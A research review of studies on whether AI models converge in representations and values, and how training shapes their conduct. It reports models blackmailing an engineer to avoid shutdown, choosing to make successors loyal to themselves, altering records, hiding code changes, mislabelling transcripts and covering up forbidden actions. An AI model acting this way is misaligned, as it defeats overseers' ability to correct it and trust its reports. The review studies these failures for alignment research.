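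They correct for this by shuffling the items, so that the picture of the cat might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and seeing how high the best score gets by chance. They then count only the excess over that level. For example, if the real score is 0.30 and the chance level is 0.10, the corrected score is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. After this correction, the convergence on measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues still found that models agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

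*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. The measure that survived was local and ignored distances, while those that failed were global and depended on distances or similar quantities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. In each model, the items are linked by adding the shortest links first and skipping any link between items that are already connected. Connecting *n* items this way takes *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that the two models have in common. This score also held up after the correction and generally rose with the models' capability.

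When You and colleagues also required the models to agree about the length of each shared link, the scores fell and the advantage of more capable models shrank. The scores fell partly because the test is strict. On the middle setting in their main figure, a link whose length differs by 10% between the two models counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a link. The shrinking advantage is more informative, since it suggests that the more capable models were not converging on the distances.

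This resembles structural realism in that the models' representations agree in their relations but differ in other features. But Fresnel's formulas survived with their quantities intact, and these models do not share quantities. Their common structure is more like a rough map that shows which towns are neighbours but not the distances between them.

Shared data could explain some of the agreement between models. A vision model and a language model learn from different kinds of data, so their agreement is more impressive than agreement between two language models trained on much the same web pages. But people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, and in both they tend to put cats with sofas rather than bridges. The results therefore don't show whether the models are converging on the world or on what people select from it. They also aren't direct evidence about values, because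 two systems can group the same situations together and pursue opposite outcomes in them.

### Values learned from different texts

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to study how values change over time. They worried that AI systems would learn present moral beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and entrench them by influencing their users. They trained one small and one large language model on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, then measured each model's values on 19 dimensions using 5,104 questions.

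The models stood in for people of each period in three tasks, in which an AI system had to keep up with changing values, anticipate later ones, or interact with a simulated population whose values it also influenced. Some methods retrained the system on each century's preferences, while others projected the trend forward. Qiu and colleagues found that a method that only followed each century in turn, without projecting, scored best at anticipating later values. They describe these results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

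The experiment is weak evidence about which values last. All 18 models started from Llama 3, which was already trained on vast amounts of recent text, so a value found in every century might come from Llama. Qiu and colleagues report that their models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends. The historical texts were also almost entirely in English, and more than two thirds of them by length came from a collection of legal documents. Even perfect models of such texts would mainly represent the people who wrote laws and books.

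In a later experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch rather than from a common starting model, and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the text and showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with a choice between a good and a bad action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

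| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, questions matched by invented documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were then given the same further training to be helpful and safe. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. So an early influence can last through later training or be reversed.

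Ordinary web text about AI was enough to raise the rate of bad choices from 31% to 45%. Two companies that train on much the same web pages should therefore expect their models to share some dispositions, good or bad, whether or not there is any other reason for them. This makes it harder to learn something from moral agreement between AI systems.

### Training in reasons and training on cases

Developers want an AI system's commitments to hold in situations they did not foresee, and whether they do depends on what the system learned in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Anthropic's Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer about to shut it down. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of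 cases.

| Further training | Cases in which the model did wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasoned about its ethics | about 3% |
| About three times as many of these | about 1% |
| Conversations in which it advised people about *their* dilemmas | about 1% |

The conversations were much less like the test than the dilemmas were, and training required only 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of conversation, compared with 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas. The model trained on the conversations also did best on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour.

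Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than giving examples alone, and that doing both seems best. Another result supports this conclusion. Claude drafted the advice, then revised it in light of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on the unrevised drafts left the rate at 19%, hardly better than no training, so the kind of conversation made little difference by itself. But the revised answers may have been better in several ways besides the reasons they gave, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasons.

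In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good responses. However, models gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had partly learned a description of someone else. In one test, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A commitment that depends on a system's name is unlikely to survive much revision of the system's model of the world.

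Success on these tests did not remove the wider problem. A later study by Anthropic acknowledges the progress on blackmail, but it looked for failures across a broad range of simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records, hid a change to computer code or mislabelled a transcript. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

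The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of training carry over further than others, but they used a limited set of tests and mostly older, smaller models. They say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey's overall assessment appears in a statement of research plans and is not an experimental result, but it covers more recent models.

Lindsey also says it may be getting harder to check whether a model has learned the reasons for a commitment. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less about why they act. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

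### From one generation of models to the next

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had not had that training. This suggests that a good score in one generation may be weak evidence of what the next will share with it. The comparison doesn't test whether values persist by themselves, because Anthropic changed its methods between releases. If successive Claude models share a value, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic trained them to have it, often with text that an earlier Claude had written.

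AI systems can also design the training of other systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of another model. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. People chose the faults and the tests, so the experiment shows that one AI system can train another to behave in ways people have specified, but leaves open whether the first system's own values would pass to a successor.

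None of these experiments follows a commitment through a series of systems in which each revises the previous one's beliefs. Such an experiment would need at least two series that start from opposite commitments and are trained on different texts. Copying would be enough to explain the result if each series kept its original commitment, but not if both arrived at the same one. In that case, researchers could test whether the cause was data the series still shared, such as the web text used to pretrain the first systems.
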